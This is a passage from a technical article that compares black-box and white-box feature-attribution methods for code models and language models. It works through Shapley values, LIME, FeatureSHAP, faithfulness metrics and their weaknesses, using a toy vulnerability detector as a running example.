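The two-call example has the same problem. Removing either `gets` or `strcpy` leaves the score at 1, because the other call keeps it there. Occlusion therefore gives 0 to both calls, as it does to the harmless statements S1 and S3. Saliency also gave 0 to everything, because of the same saturation.

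### Replacing a part instead of removing it

An explainer can also fill the gap with other code. A masked language model proposes replacements for the hidden part, and the explainer subtracts the average output over those replacements from the original output:

$$\text{substitution}_i = f(x) - \sum_t p(t \mid x_{\setminus i}) \, f(x_{i \leftarrow t})$$

Here $x_{i \leftarrow t}$ is the input with t in place of part i, and p is the probability that the masked language model gives to t. Cito and colleagues used such replacements to search for one edit that flips the output. This formula instead weights every replacement by p, so more natural ones count more.

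Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do something similar without a masked language model. They divide the probability of a response given the full prompt by its probability when one prompt token is unknown, and take the logarithm. To get the second probability, they average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model under study assigns to each one in that position. A generative model predicts only from left to right, so they use Bayes' rule to account for the text after the gap. The method requires the model's probabilities for text that the explainer supplies, which Shilpika and colleagues note are easy to get when the model runs locally rather than through a vendor's interface. It can also take a lot of computation, since a full average over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens means scoring the response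 100,000 times for each prompt token.

Substitution scores also depend on how predictable a token is. Suppose a simpler detector outputs 1 for any function that contains `gets` and 0 for all others. Occlusion gives `gets` a score of 1. If the masked language model assigns 60% probability to `gets` in that position and 40% to harmless calls, the detector's average output is 0.6 and `gets` scores 0.4. If the surrounding code makes a token almost certain, that token scores close to 0, however much the detector depends on it. Excluding the original token from the replacements restores the score of 1 in this case.

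In the two-call example, substitution gives 0 to both calls, because whatever replaces one of them, the other keeps the score at 1.

### Fitting a linear model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several parts at once. As Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, describe it, LIME randomly switches parts of the input on and off, queries the model on each result and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the answers. Let $z_i$ be 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit chooses the weights w that minimise

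$$\sum_z \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2$$

and $w_i$ is the score of part i. The factor π(z) gives more influence to altered inputs that are close to the original, which makes the explanation local.

S1 and S3 have no effect in the two-call example, so only four cases matter. The detector's score is 0 with neither call present and 1 in the other three cases. If all four count equally, the weight for `gets` is the average score with `gets` minus the average score without it, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The weight for `strcpy` is also 1/2, and the constant $w_0$ is 1/4. The fitted model predicts 0.25 with neither call, 0.75 with either one alone and 1.25 with both. It is off by 0.25 in every case because a linear model can't represent that adding the second call doesn't raise the score.

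The result also depends on π. If each missing call reduces an input's weight in the fit to a quarter, the cases without `gets` have a weighted average score of 0.8, and each call receives 0.2. As the fit gives more weight to inputs close to the original, both calls' scores approach 0, which is the score occlusion gives. LIME's scores for the same verdict can therefore range from 0 to 1/2 depending on π, a setting that a developer may never check.

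### Shapley values

The Shapley value's average over orders is also a sum over sets of parts, which is how *Genshin* (2024) writes it for the tokens of a text. With N as the set of all n parts,

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output from adding part i to the set S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

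In the two-call example, adding `gets` raises the score by 1 if `strcpy` hasn't been added yet and by 0 if it has. `gets` comes before `strcpy` in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and so is that of `strcpy`. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the scores of the full function and the empty one.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, is a family of methods for applying Shapley values to model outputs. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the parts, which is practical for four statements but not for a long function. A sampling estimate adds the parts one by one in a random order, records each change in the output, and averages each part's changes over many orders. In the two-call example, each order gives `gets` a value of either 0 or 1, so the standard error after 100 orders is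 0.05.

The sampling routine in the SHAP library extends a 2010 method and assumes that features are independent, which parts of a program rarely are. For example, `gets(buf)` depends on the declaration of `buf`, but many of the combinations the routine tries contain one without the other.

The methods give these scores in the two-call example:

| Method | Access needed | `gets` | `strcpy` |
|---|---|---|---|
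| Occlusion | black-box | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution | black-box | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, all inputs weighted equally | black-box | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | black-box | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Saliency | white-box | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | white-box | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two black-box methods can therefore disagree while each agrees with a white-box method. In this example, the scores depend on whether a method covers only small changes to the full function or also inputs that lack both calls, not on whether it has access to the model's internals.

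### Scoring a generated program

All of these formulas need a number for the output, but a language model that writes code returns text. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) gets a number by removing some of a prompt's tokens, running the model again and measuring how similar the new response is to the original. The similarity measure counts the words the two responses share and gives rare words more weight. The method needs only black-box access.

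The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and comparing the average score of the original words with that of the inserted ones. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores can't distinguish original words from inserted ones, so about half of TokenSHAP's difference could come from chance or the test's design.

The tool that Vitale and colleagues first described in December 2025, FeatureSHAP, adapts this approach to programming tasks. It has three components:

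- The splitter divides the input into meaningful parts. For a written prompt, GPT-4.1-mini does this by copying out passages that must add up to exactly the original text. For source code, a parser separates the method's declaration from its top-level statements.
- The modifier alters the chosen parts. In the experiments, it simply deletes them.
- The comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original. For generated code, it uses CodeBLEU, which compares token sequences, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. For written summaries of code, it uses BERTScore, which compares meaning through a language model's embeddings.

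The splitter makes the calculation much smaller. A prompt of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, but grouping the tokens into eight requirements or statements leaves only 2⁸ = 256. However, the scores depend on the grouping, which can change between runs. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each of 1,140 prompts. On average, the most common division appeared in 86% of the runs, but for the least stable prompt it appeared in only 20%. Cai and Wunder describe a similar risk with images, where LIME groups pixels into regions and can cut a meaningful shape in two.

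The comparator has to return a degree of similarity because a pass-or-fail test can't measure partial changes. If the original program and the altered one both fail their tests, the comparison shows no difference. But Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that textual similarity may not reflect how a program behaves. For example, deleting the requirement to ignore letter case might remove a single call to `lower()` from a long program. CodeBLEU would rate the two programs as almost identical, so the requirement would get a low score even though the program now gives different answers.

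### What a sampling ratio of 0 leaves

For each part, TokenSHAP averages the similarity over the tested combinations that include the part and subtracts the average over those that don't. It always tests the inputs with exactly one part missing, and a setting called the sampling ratio determines how many random combinations it adds. Vitale and colleagues set this ratio to 0 to save queries, so they tested only the inputs with one part missing.

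That changes what the scores mean. Let $o_i$ be the drop in similarity when only part i is missing, which is its occlusion score, and let $\bar{o}$ be the average of these drops over all n parts. The tested inputs that include part i are those from which some other part is missing. Subtracting the two averages gives

$$\varphi_i = \frac{n}{n-1} \, (o_i - \bar{o})$$

At a ratio of 0, the "Shapley value" is therefore an occlusion score measured from the average. It ignores what happens when two parts are missing together, which Shapley values are used to account for. In the two-call example, removing any one of the four statements leaves the score at 1, so this formula gives every statement 0, whereas the true Shapley value of each call is 1/2.

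The same thing could easily happen with a prompt. If a developer states a requirement twice, the generated program may stay the same when only one of the statements is removed. Both would then score low, and the developer might conclude that the model had ignored the requirement.

A higher ratio restores the missing combinations. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that the scores came closer to those from the full set once the ratio reached 0.4. Even the full set doesn't give exact Shapley values, because their average weights all combinations equally and the Shapley formula doesn't. For Mothilal and Tan's three-input model, equal weighting over all eight combinations gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The difference is small here, and much less serious than the effect of setting the ratio to 0.

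### A noise test with a built-in advantage

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for code, and on GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model. The models wrote Python functions from descriptions and summarised existing functions. In the noise test, the researchers inserted an irrelevant part into each input, either a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, or a passage from another input in the same benchmark. They kept only the inputs whose output stayed exactly the same and measured the share of the total score that went to the irrelevant part.

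The 2026 journal version adds a comparison with TokenSHAP, for which the researchers summed the scores of the inserted tokens. The table shows the range of average scores across the four models, where lower scores are better.

| Inserted part and task | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini's guess | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, writing code | 0.010–0.029 | 0.044–0.102 | not tested | 0.161–0.180 |
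| Nonsense, summarising code | 0.017–0.049 | 0.041–0.097 | not tested | 0.173–0.194 |
| Other input, writing code | 0.009–0.025 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| Other input, summarising code | 0.017–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 in every case. But the way the researchers selected the cases makes a low score likely for any method that removes parts of the input. Deleting the inserted part restores the original input, and the researchers kept only cases in which both inputs produced the same output, so the inserted part's occlusion score is 0. With a sampling ratio of 0, no part can score lower, provided the splitter keeps the inserted text together and the model repeats its output.

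Vitale and colleagues also say they excluded inputs with more than 12 parts so that exact Shapley values would be feasible to compute, which doesn't fit with a ratio of 0. If they did use exact values in this test, the guarantee would be weaker. For an input with n parts, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/n to the case in which every other part is present, so with eight parts, the selection would fix one eighth of the inserted part's score. The rest would depend on how the model reacts to the noise when other parts are missing. In their efficiency measurements, however, FeatureSHAP made about seven altered queries per prompt for code generation. That is consistent with removing one part at a time, since an exact calculation for seven parts would need 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

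The comparison with TokenSHAP isn't quite fair either. FeatureSHAP deletes the whole inserted sentence, and the selection guarantees that this has no effect. TokenSHAP deletes one token at a time, which leaves a damaged sentence about zebras in the prompt that the model isn't guaranteed to ignore.

The most revealing results came from GPT-5-mini, which was given the prompt and the output and had to guess how much each part of the prompt mattered, without running any altered inputs. It still gave the inserted parts very little weight, and in two of the eight comparisons its scores were not significantly different from FeatureSHAP's. Vitale and colleagues point out that a language model can recognise noise because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. But if a language model can do well without any evidence of what the explained model relied on, the test can't distinguish a faithful explanation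 from a plausible one.

The test also doesn't check the scores of the other parts. A method that gave the inserted part 0 and divided the score randomly among the other parts would get a perfect result. Vitale and colleagues limited the test to inserted parts because only those were known to be irrelevant. A more demanding test could insert a requirement that changes the output and check whether it scores high.

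Their survey can't fill this gap. The 37 participants came from the researchers' academic network and included 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry. Each person rated six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's outputs, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important, so the answers measure plausibility. Participants had no other explanations to compare these with, so it isn't clear whether random highlighting of sensible-looking parts would have scored much lower. One participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the other requirements.

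### Gradients from queries alone

An explainer can also estimate gradients without access to the model's internals. The method, which Cai and Wunder call GEEX, adds random noise to the numbers in the input and checks whether the output tends to be higher when a given number goes up. For m samples of normally distributed noise ε with variance σ², the estimate is

$$\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{1}{m \sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{m} f(x + \varepsilon_k) \, \varepsilon_k$$

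Saturation affects this estimate as it does a real gradient, so in the two-call example the estimate is close to 0 near the full function. To avoid this, Cai and Wunder repeat the estimate at points along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one, as integrated gradients does. They prove that the scores satisfy completeness as the number of samples grows. With a baseline that contains neither call, each call would score about 1/2.

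Cai and Wunder concentrate on images, for which they report better results than earlier black-box methods and results competitive with white-box ones. The method is harder to apply to code because a code model's interface accepts only tokens, and a token such as `gets` can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Altering the token's embedding would allow small changes, but submitting altered embeddings requires more than black-box access.

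One way around this is to vary the probability that a part is present. If the explainer keeps `gets` with probability p and `strcpy` with probability q, the expected score is p + q − pq, and its derivative with respect to p is 1 − q. As both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, this derivative averages 1/2, which is the Shapley value of `gets`.

For any model, Shapley values are integrated gradients of the expected output, with the probability of keeping each part as the input. If each part arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, it is present at time α with probability α, and all orders of arrival are equally likely. Averaging over the path from α = 0 to α = 1 is therefore the same as averaging over the orders. Every query is an ordinary program with some parts missing, so black-box access is enough.

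### What complete scores can't settle

Completeness can make a score less useful for predicting what a change to the input would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

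Their theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model behaves when one input changes by a small amount, up to δ in either direction. The person has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises and that it falls, and has to choose between them using only the attribution scores. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when that is true, each taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. For any way of using the scores,

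$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously within a small range around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

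Two models with a single input x show why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1. Model F outputs x. Model G starts at 0, rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, and then falls with slope −2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in both. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of F and lowers that of G. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the real input and then adjust the model elsewhere to produce any score.

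The theorem is about guarantees, so the scores could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which involved code. They used attribution scores to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

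Several approaches fall outside the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the real input. Occlusion and LIME aren't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, querying the model at enough nearby inputs gives the right answer with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but this can take many queries. In their example with ten inputs, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000.

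Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A statement that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover scores based on deleting code. The same ambiguity still arises as soon as there are two statements. Compare the toy detector with another one that requires both calls:

score = max(0, a + b − 1)

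Both detectors give the full function a score of 1 and the empty function 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each call for both detectors. But deleting `gets` clears the second detector's warning and not the first's. A developer can't predict this difference from the scores, but can find it by querying each detector once with `gets` removed.

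## What removing code from the input can and cannot show

A developer who deletes a statement and queries the model again learns the model's output on the shorter program. Most black-box explanations turn this fact into a claim about the original program, namely that the deleted statement mattered to its output. The step from one to the other rests on three premises:

1. The output changed when the explainer removed a part S.
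2. The altered input differs from the original only in lacking S.
3. The model treats the altered input as it treats normal ones.

If all three hold, S mattered. With code, each of them can fail.

### Deleting a line changes other lines

A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the explainer has to repeat both queries to establish whether removing S changed the output. An unchanged output is weak evidence that S was irrelevant, because another part of the input may have the same effect, as in the two-call example. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that large language models may answer from what they learned in training rather than from the input. Suppose a prompt asks for a list sorted in ascending order. If the developer deletes "in ascending order", the model will probably still sort that way, because most code does. The phrase would score near zero, although the model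 might have sorted in descending order if the prompt had asked for it.

The premise that nothing else changed is harder to satisfy for code than for prose. Deleting S1 from the toy function leaves `buf` undeclared, and other deletions leave valid code that means something else:

```c
if (verbose)
    log(n);
memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

Suppose `if (verbose)` controls only `log(n);`, and the next statement is a `memcpy` that copies n bytes every time the code runs. Deleting `log(n);` makes the `if` apply to the `memcpy`, so the copy happens only when `verbose` is set. A detector that follows the order of execution might change its score for that reason, and occlusion would then attribute the change to the logging call. A reducer that works on the syntax tree avoids this error because the grammar requires an `if` to have a body, so the reducer can't delete `log(n);` alone.

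Deletion also makes the function shorter. Bian and colleagues found detectors that treat length as a sign of vulnerability. With such a detector, cutting any ten lines may lower the score. A useful control is to delete other parts of the same size and check whether the score falls as much.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Research on text challenged the remaining premise, that the model treats altered inputs normally. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They used gradients to estimate importance and a beam search (which keeps several candidates at each step) to find the shortest reduced inputs.

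One model answered questions about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about passages and questions about images both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. In a third task, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words.

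People couldn't do the same. Their score on questions about passages fell from 81 to 32 when the questions were reduced. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced input beside one with words removed at random, the people picked each about equally often on most tasks.

The model may not have relied on "did". The passage stayed whole, so the model may have had a default answer for it that it would give to almost any question. Querying the model with the passage and no question would test this. The same control is worth running before program reduction. If a detector flags an empty function, the fragment that survives reduction doesn't explain the output, because the detector gives the same output without any code.

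Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about a meaningless input, so they trained their models further to give uncertain answers on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average length of reduced questions about passages rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The remedy was partial, because the average for the other two tasks stayed below three words.

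SIVAND's corrupted Java methods raise the same doubt, since code2vec gave a confident name to a fragment that no programmer would write.

### The out-of-distribution argument

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those a model was trained on. Many researchers had objected to explaining models with such inputs because nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this version of the objection is too weak, because for any one trained model, the explainer's change to the input clearly caused the drop. To ask how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on such inputs is to ask about a different model.

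Hase and colleagues argue that people who read that a token was important take this to mean that the model learned to treat it as evidence. The training data largely determine how the model responds to inputs that resemble them. On inputs unlike anything in training, its response depends more on its random initial weights and on settings chosen by its designers. An explanation built from such responses therefore conveys something other than what its reader expects. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

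As an extreme case, suppose someone trains a model to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score depends on the model's output for the mask token, but the training data can't have taught the model that output because the token never appeared in it.

Random initialisation also affects a model's outputs on normal inputs, so the argument is about degree. A developer can check this for code by training the same detector several times with different random seeds and comparing the outputs on the altered programs. If these differ much more across seeds than the outputs on whole programs do, an explanation based on the altered programs partly reflects the choice of seed.

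### Four replies

One remedy is to keep the altered code parseable or even compilable. This prevents the most obvious damage, and models that read syntax trees need parseable code anyway. However, code that parses can still be unlike anything in the training data, as SIVAND's fragments are.

Another option is to replace S, the part of the code being tested, instead of deleting it. This is the idea behind the naturalness condition for counterfactual explanations. The altered input looks normal, but it now differs from the original both in lacking S and in containing the replacement. If a masked language model replaces `log` with `system`, which runs a command, and the risk score rises, the new call caused the rise.

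Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They removed the same random words each time and used the drop in accuracy to measure how unusual the altered inputs were for the model. Replacing words with a mask token and blocking the model's attention to them both did well. Deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the better of those two. Averaging over natural replacements proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. However, accuracy is a doubtful measure for natural replacements, because they can change the right answer. If "a dull film" becomes "a great film", accuracy falls even if the new sentence is not unusual for the model.

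A third reply is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. In what Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training, each training input gets an added copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on inputs with missing parts by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the ways of removing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for training with masked tokens, which did not reduce performance but took about twice as many passes through the training data. Vafa and colleagues' word dropout, which Khati and colleagues applied to code, uses the same idea.

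Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. This objection doesn't apply if developers train the model this way from the start and deploy it. An explainer who can only query a commercial model cannot retrain it.

The last reply is to accept the strange inputs and draw weaker conclusions from them. If a detector flags a harmless fragment, that is still a useful fact about the detector. Feng and colleagues take this view of one of their examples, in which the model gave low importance to the only word that identified the team in question. They blame the model, not the method that exposed the problem. Broken code is also less unusual than broken prose. An assistant built into an editor regularly receives half-written functions, so its behaviour on them matters in practice.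 But the fact that a model flags a fragment does not show that it flagged the whole function because of that fragment.

### Rewriting a program without breaking it

A programmer can test a code model by rewriting a program so that it looks different but behaves identically, which is rarely possible with prose. The rewritten program is complete, it runs, and the correct answer stays the same. If the model's answer changes more than it would across repeated queries with the same program, the model relied on how the code looks.

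Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine language models to predict what Python programs return. They rewrote the programs in five ways: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`), swapping the branches of an `if`, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and moving a loop's last iterations outside it. In one example, the model SemCoder correctly predicted the result of a function that collects numbers in a set called `arr`, but got the result wrong after they renamed the set `eAJMfVcq`.

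The largest reported drops are hard to interpret. On a benchmark of 479 contest programs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6% when loop iterations were moved. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how many programs had a loop that they could rewrite in this way. If only about 30% did and the rest counted as failures, two strong models would both score close to 30%, as these did.

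Renaming gives firmer evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the renamed programs, so nearly every program must have had a renamed version, and missing versions can't explain why Gemini 3 fell to 68.1%. Most of the smaller models improved after renaming, which is odd because a meaningless name shouldn't help. Each program had up to two renamed versions, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt.

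As an explanation method, renaming resembles occlusion, because it removes the information in a name while leaving the program intact. Rabin and colleagues did this by renaming variables to `var`. The choice of new name still matters, because a name like `eAJMfVcq` is valid Python but rare in real programs. An ordinary name such as `items` would make a fairer test. No rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour can remove its buffer overflow, so this method can show that a model relies on things that should be irrelevant, but can't confirm that it relies on the flaw.

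The complementary test makes a small edit that does change the right answer. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) changed one operator, keyword or number at a time, for instance `a < b` to `a <= b`. They kept only edited programs that ran without error and returned a different result. When several qualified, they chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's. They then counted how often a model predicted the original program's result for the edited program. This error, which they call reversion, strongly suggests that the model recognised a familiar program and missed the edit.

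Earlier models often made this error on common functions such as binary search. They rarely made it on programs sampled at random from a small artificial language, which have no familiar original for a model to fall back on, although they got many of those answers wrong. The newest models in the study, reasoning models from early 2025 such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were almost always right on every set of programs and almost never made the error. Reliance on surface patterns therefore needs to be tested in each model, since results from older models may not hold for newer ones.

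### Turning deletion into a score

Researchers also use deletion to judge explanations, by measuring their fidelity. The two standard formulas come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original output, S the highlighted parts, x∖S the input without them and x_S the input with nothing else. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

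High comprehensiveness is good, since removing S should hurt. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it is the confidence lost when only S remains. (Some papers, including that of Hsia and colleagues, reverse the sign.)

With the detector's score as f, the two-call example gives these values:

| Highlighted statements | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| `gets` | 0 | 0 |
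| `gets` and `strcpy` | 1 | 0 |
| S1 and S3 | 0 | 1 |

ddmin's answer, `gets` alone, has the best possible sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness. The two calls that a counterfactual explanation has to change do perfectly on both. A low score can thus mean that an explanation answers a different question, and not that it is wrong.

An attribution ranks the parts without saying where S should end, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off or average over many. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over all of them. For an input of L parts, let x∖ₗ be the input without its l highest-ranked parts and xₗ the input with only those. The averages are

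$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{l=0}^{L} \big[ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus l}) \big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{l=0}^{L} \big[ f(x) - f(x_l) \big]$$

κ is the averaged comprehensiveness and σ is the averaged sufficiency. In the toy function, a ranking that puts the two calls first has κ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2. Random rankings average 1/3 on both. Occlusion and saliency score all four statements 0, so breaking the tie at random gives the same averages.

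For a model that writes text, f has to measure how much of the original output remains. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the new text still implies the original sentence. It reports that comprehensiveness is limited whichever method picks the input sentences, because models can write plausible text from memory.

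All of these scores depend on the model's output for incomplete inputs, so the out-of-distribution problem affects them too. Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited this by training a second network to recognise whether an input was whole, contained only the highlighted words or lacked them, and to set the probabilities accordingly. On whole inputs, the predictions and explanations stayed the same. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME got without the manipulation. Scores can therefore rise sharply while the model's behaviour on real inputs stays the same. This doesn't show that ordinary scores are wrong, since no honest developer would build such a model.

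The choice between deletion and replacement matters here too. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and counted how many it beat, which controls for the damage that any deletion would do. The paper tested attention and gradients on text tasks, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat 86.4% of the random sets if the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% if they were replaced with tokens from other examples. Switching from deletion to replacement moved attention across the paper's threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 such comparisons.

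In nearly a third of the English tests with deletion, the explanation did worse than random tokens. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both ways of removing tokens and trusting a result more when the two agree. Even then, a score may reflect how much of the input a method removes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

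### Methods that win by construction

If a good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, an explainer can search for these directly. Hase and colleagues did this with parallel local search, in which ten searches each start from a random set of tokens, make small changes and keep those that improve the score. Every method had a limit of about 1,000 passes through the model. The table gives averages over five text datasets, in percentage points, for BERT models with normal and counterfactual training.

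| Method | Sufficiency, normal | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, normal | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 17.7 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Random search | −5.6 | −1.4 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Parallel local search | −7.2 | −4.6 | 58.9 | 44.7 |

(Negative sufficiency means that the model became more confident when it saw only the chosen tokens.)

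Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, and plain gradients did so badly that Hase and colleagues left them out of the main results. Counterfactual training made both search methods score worse. Hase and colleagues explain that normally trained models behave erratically on incomplete inputs, so a search can more easily find sets of tokens that push their confidence to 0 or 1. Their higher scores are therefore no reason to prefer these models. All the tasks were text classification, such as checking a claim against a document, and none involved code.

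Random search beat integrated gradients on both measures, even though it tries sets of tokens at random and keeps the best, without using any theory of which tokens matter to the model. It won because it computed the score for each candidate set, whereas integrated gradients did not compute that score.

Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if a search can find the explanation that maximises it. Their algorithm ranks words one at a time, from most to least important, and at each step keeps the partial rankings with the best κ − σ. On film reviews averaging 19 words, it scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP, 0.481 for integrated gradients, 0.469 for occlusion and 0.218 for saliency.

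Some metrics give one explanation method the best score by definition. One common metric is the rank correlation between each word's score and the drop in the model's output when only that word is removed. An occlusion score is that drop, so occlusion gets a correlation of exactly 1. Any explanation method can be turned into such a metric by measuring how far other explanations are from its own.

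Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to establish. Zhou and Shah see no reason to avoid searching for the explanation with the best score. If high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are what make an explanation good, they argue, searching for the best one is more direct than designing another method and hoping it scores well. They are right for a developer who wants to know which few lines keep the warning in place. ddmin also scores best on sufficiency by construction, which is why such a developer would use it.

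Fidelity is poor evidence of whether a search method or a gradient-based method better reflects what a code model relied on. Integrated gradients computes its scores without deleting any code, so fidelity tests whether those scores predict the effect of deletion. A search method has already run the queries that make up the fidelity score, so a high result shows that the search worked but adds little about faithfulness.

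Zhou and Shah tested their search against a known answer, which it couldn't optimise for. They assigned the labels of film reviews at random and inserted words that gave the label away, so that a model could succeed only by using those words. With single inserted words, their search, LIME and occlusion always ranked the right words highest. With inserted sentences for both labels, the search placed 67% of the inserted words among the top-ranked ones, compared with 72% for LIME and occlusion and 70% for saliency. When only one label had an inserted sentence, the search scored 92% and LIME 84%, though Zhou and Shah note that this set-up matches how κ and σ work. The search had a large lead on κ − σ, but it was roughly level with the other methods when both labels had inserted sentences. Saliency was also nearly level on that test, despite coming last by a wide margin on fidelity.

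They conclude that explanations should be judged by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding a spurious association before deployment. A search can't pass such a test just by computing the score.

### Faithful for which changes?

A proposal from 2026 builds the out-of-distribution argument into the definition of faithfulness. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs define it relative to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing tokens with a mask. An attribution is faithful for that family if it meets two conditions:

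- Agreement: the scores predict what each intervention does to the output, within a tolerance ξ.
- Validity: training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

They argue that both families of methods fall short of this standard on ordinary models. Deletion and masking usually fail on validity. Gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing part of the input.

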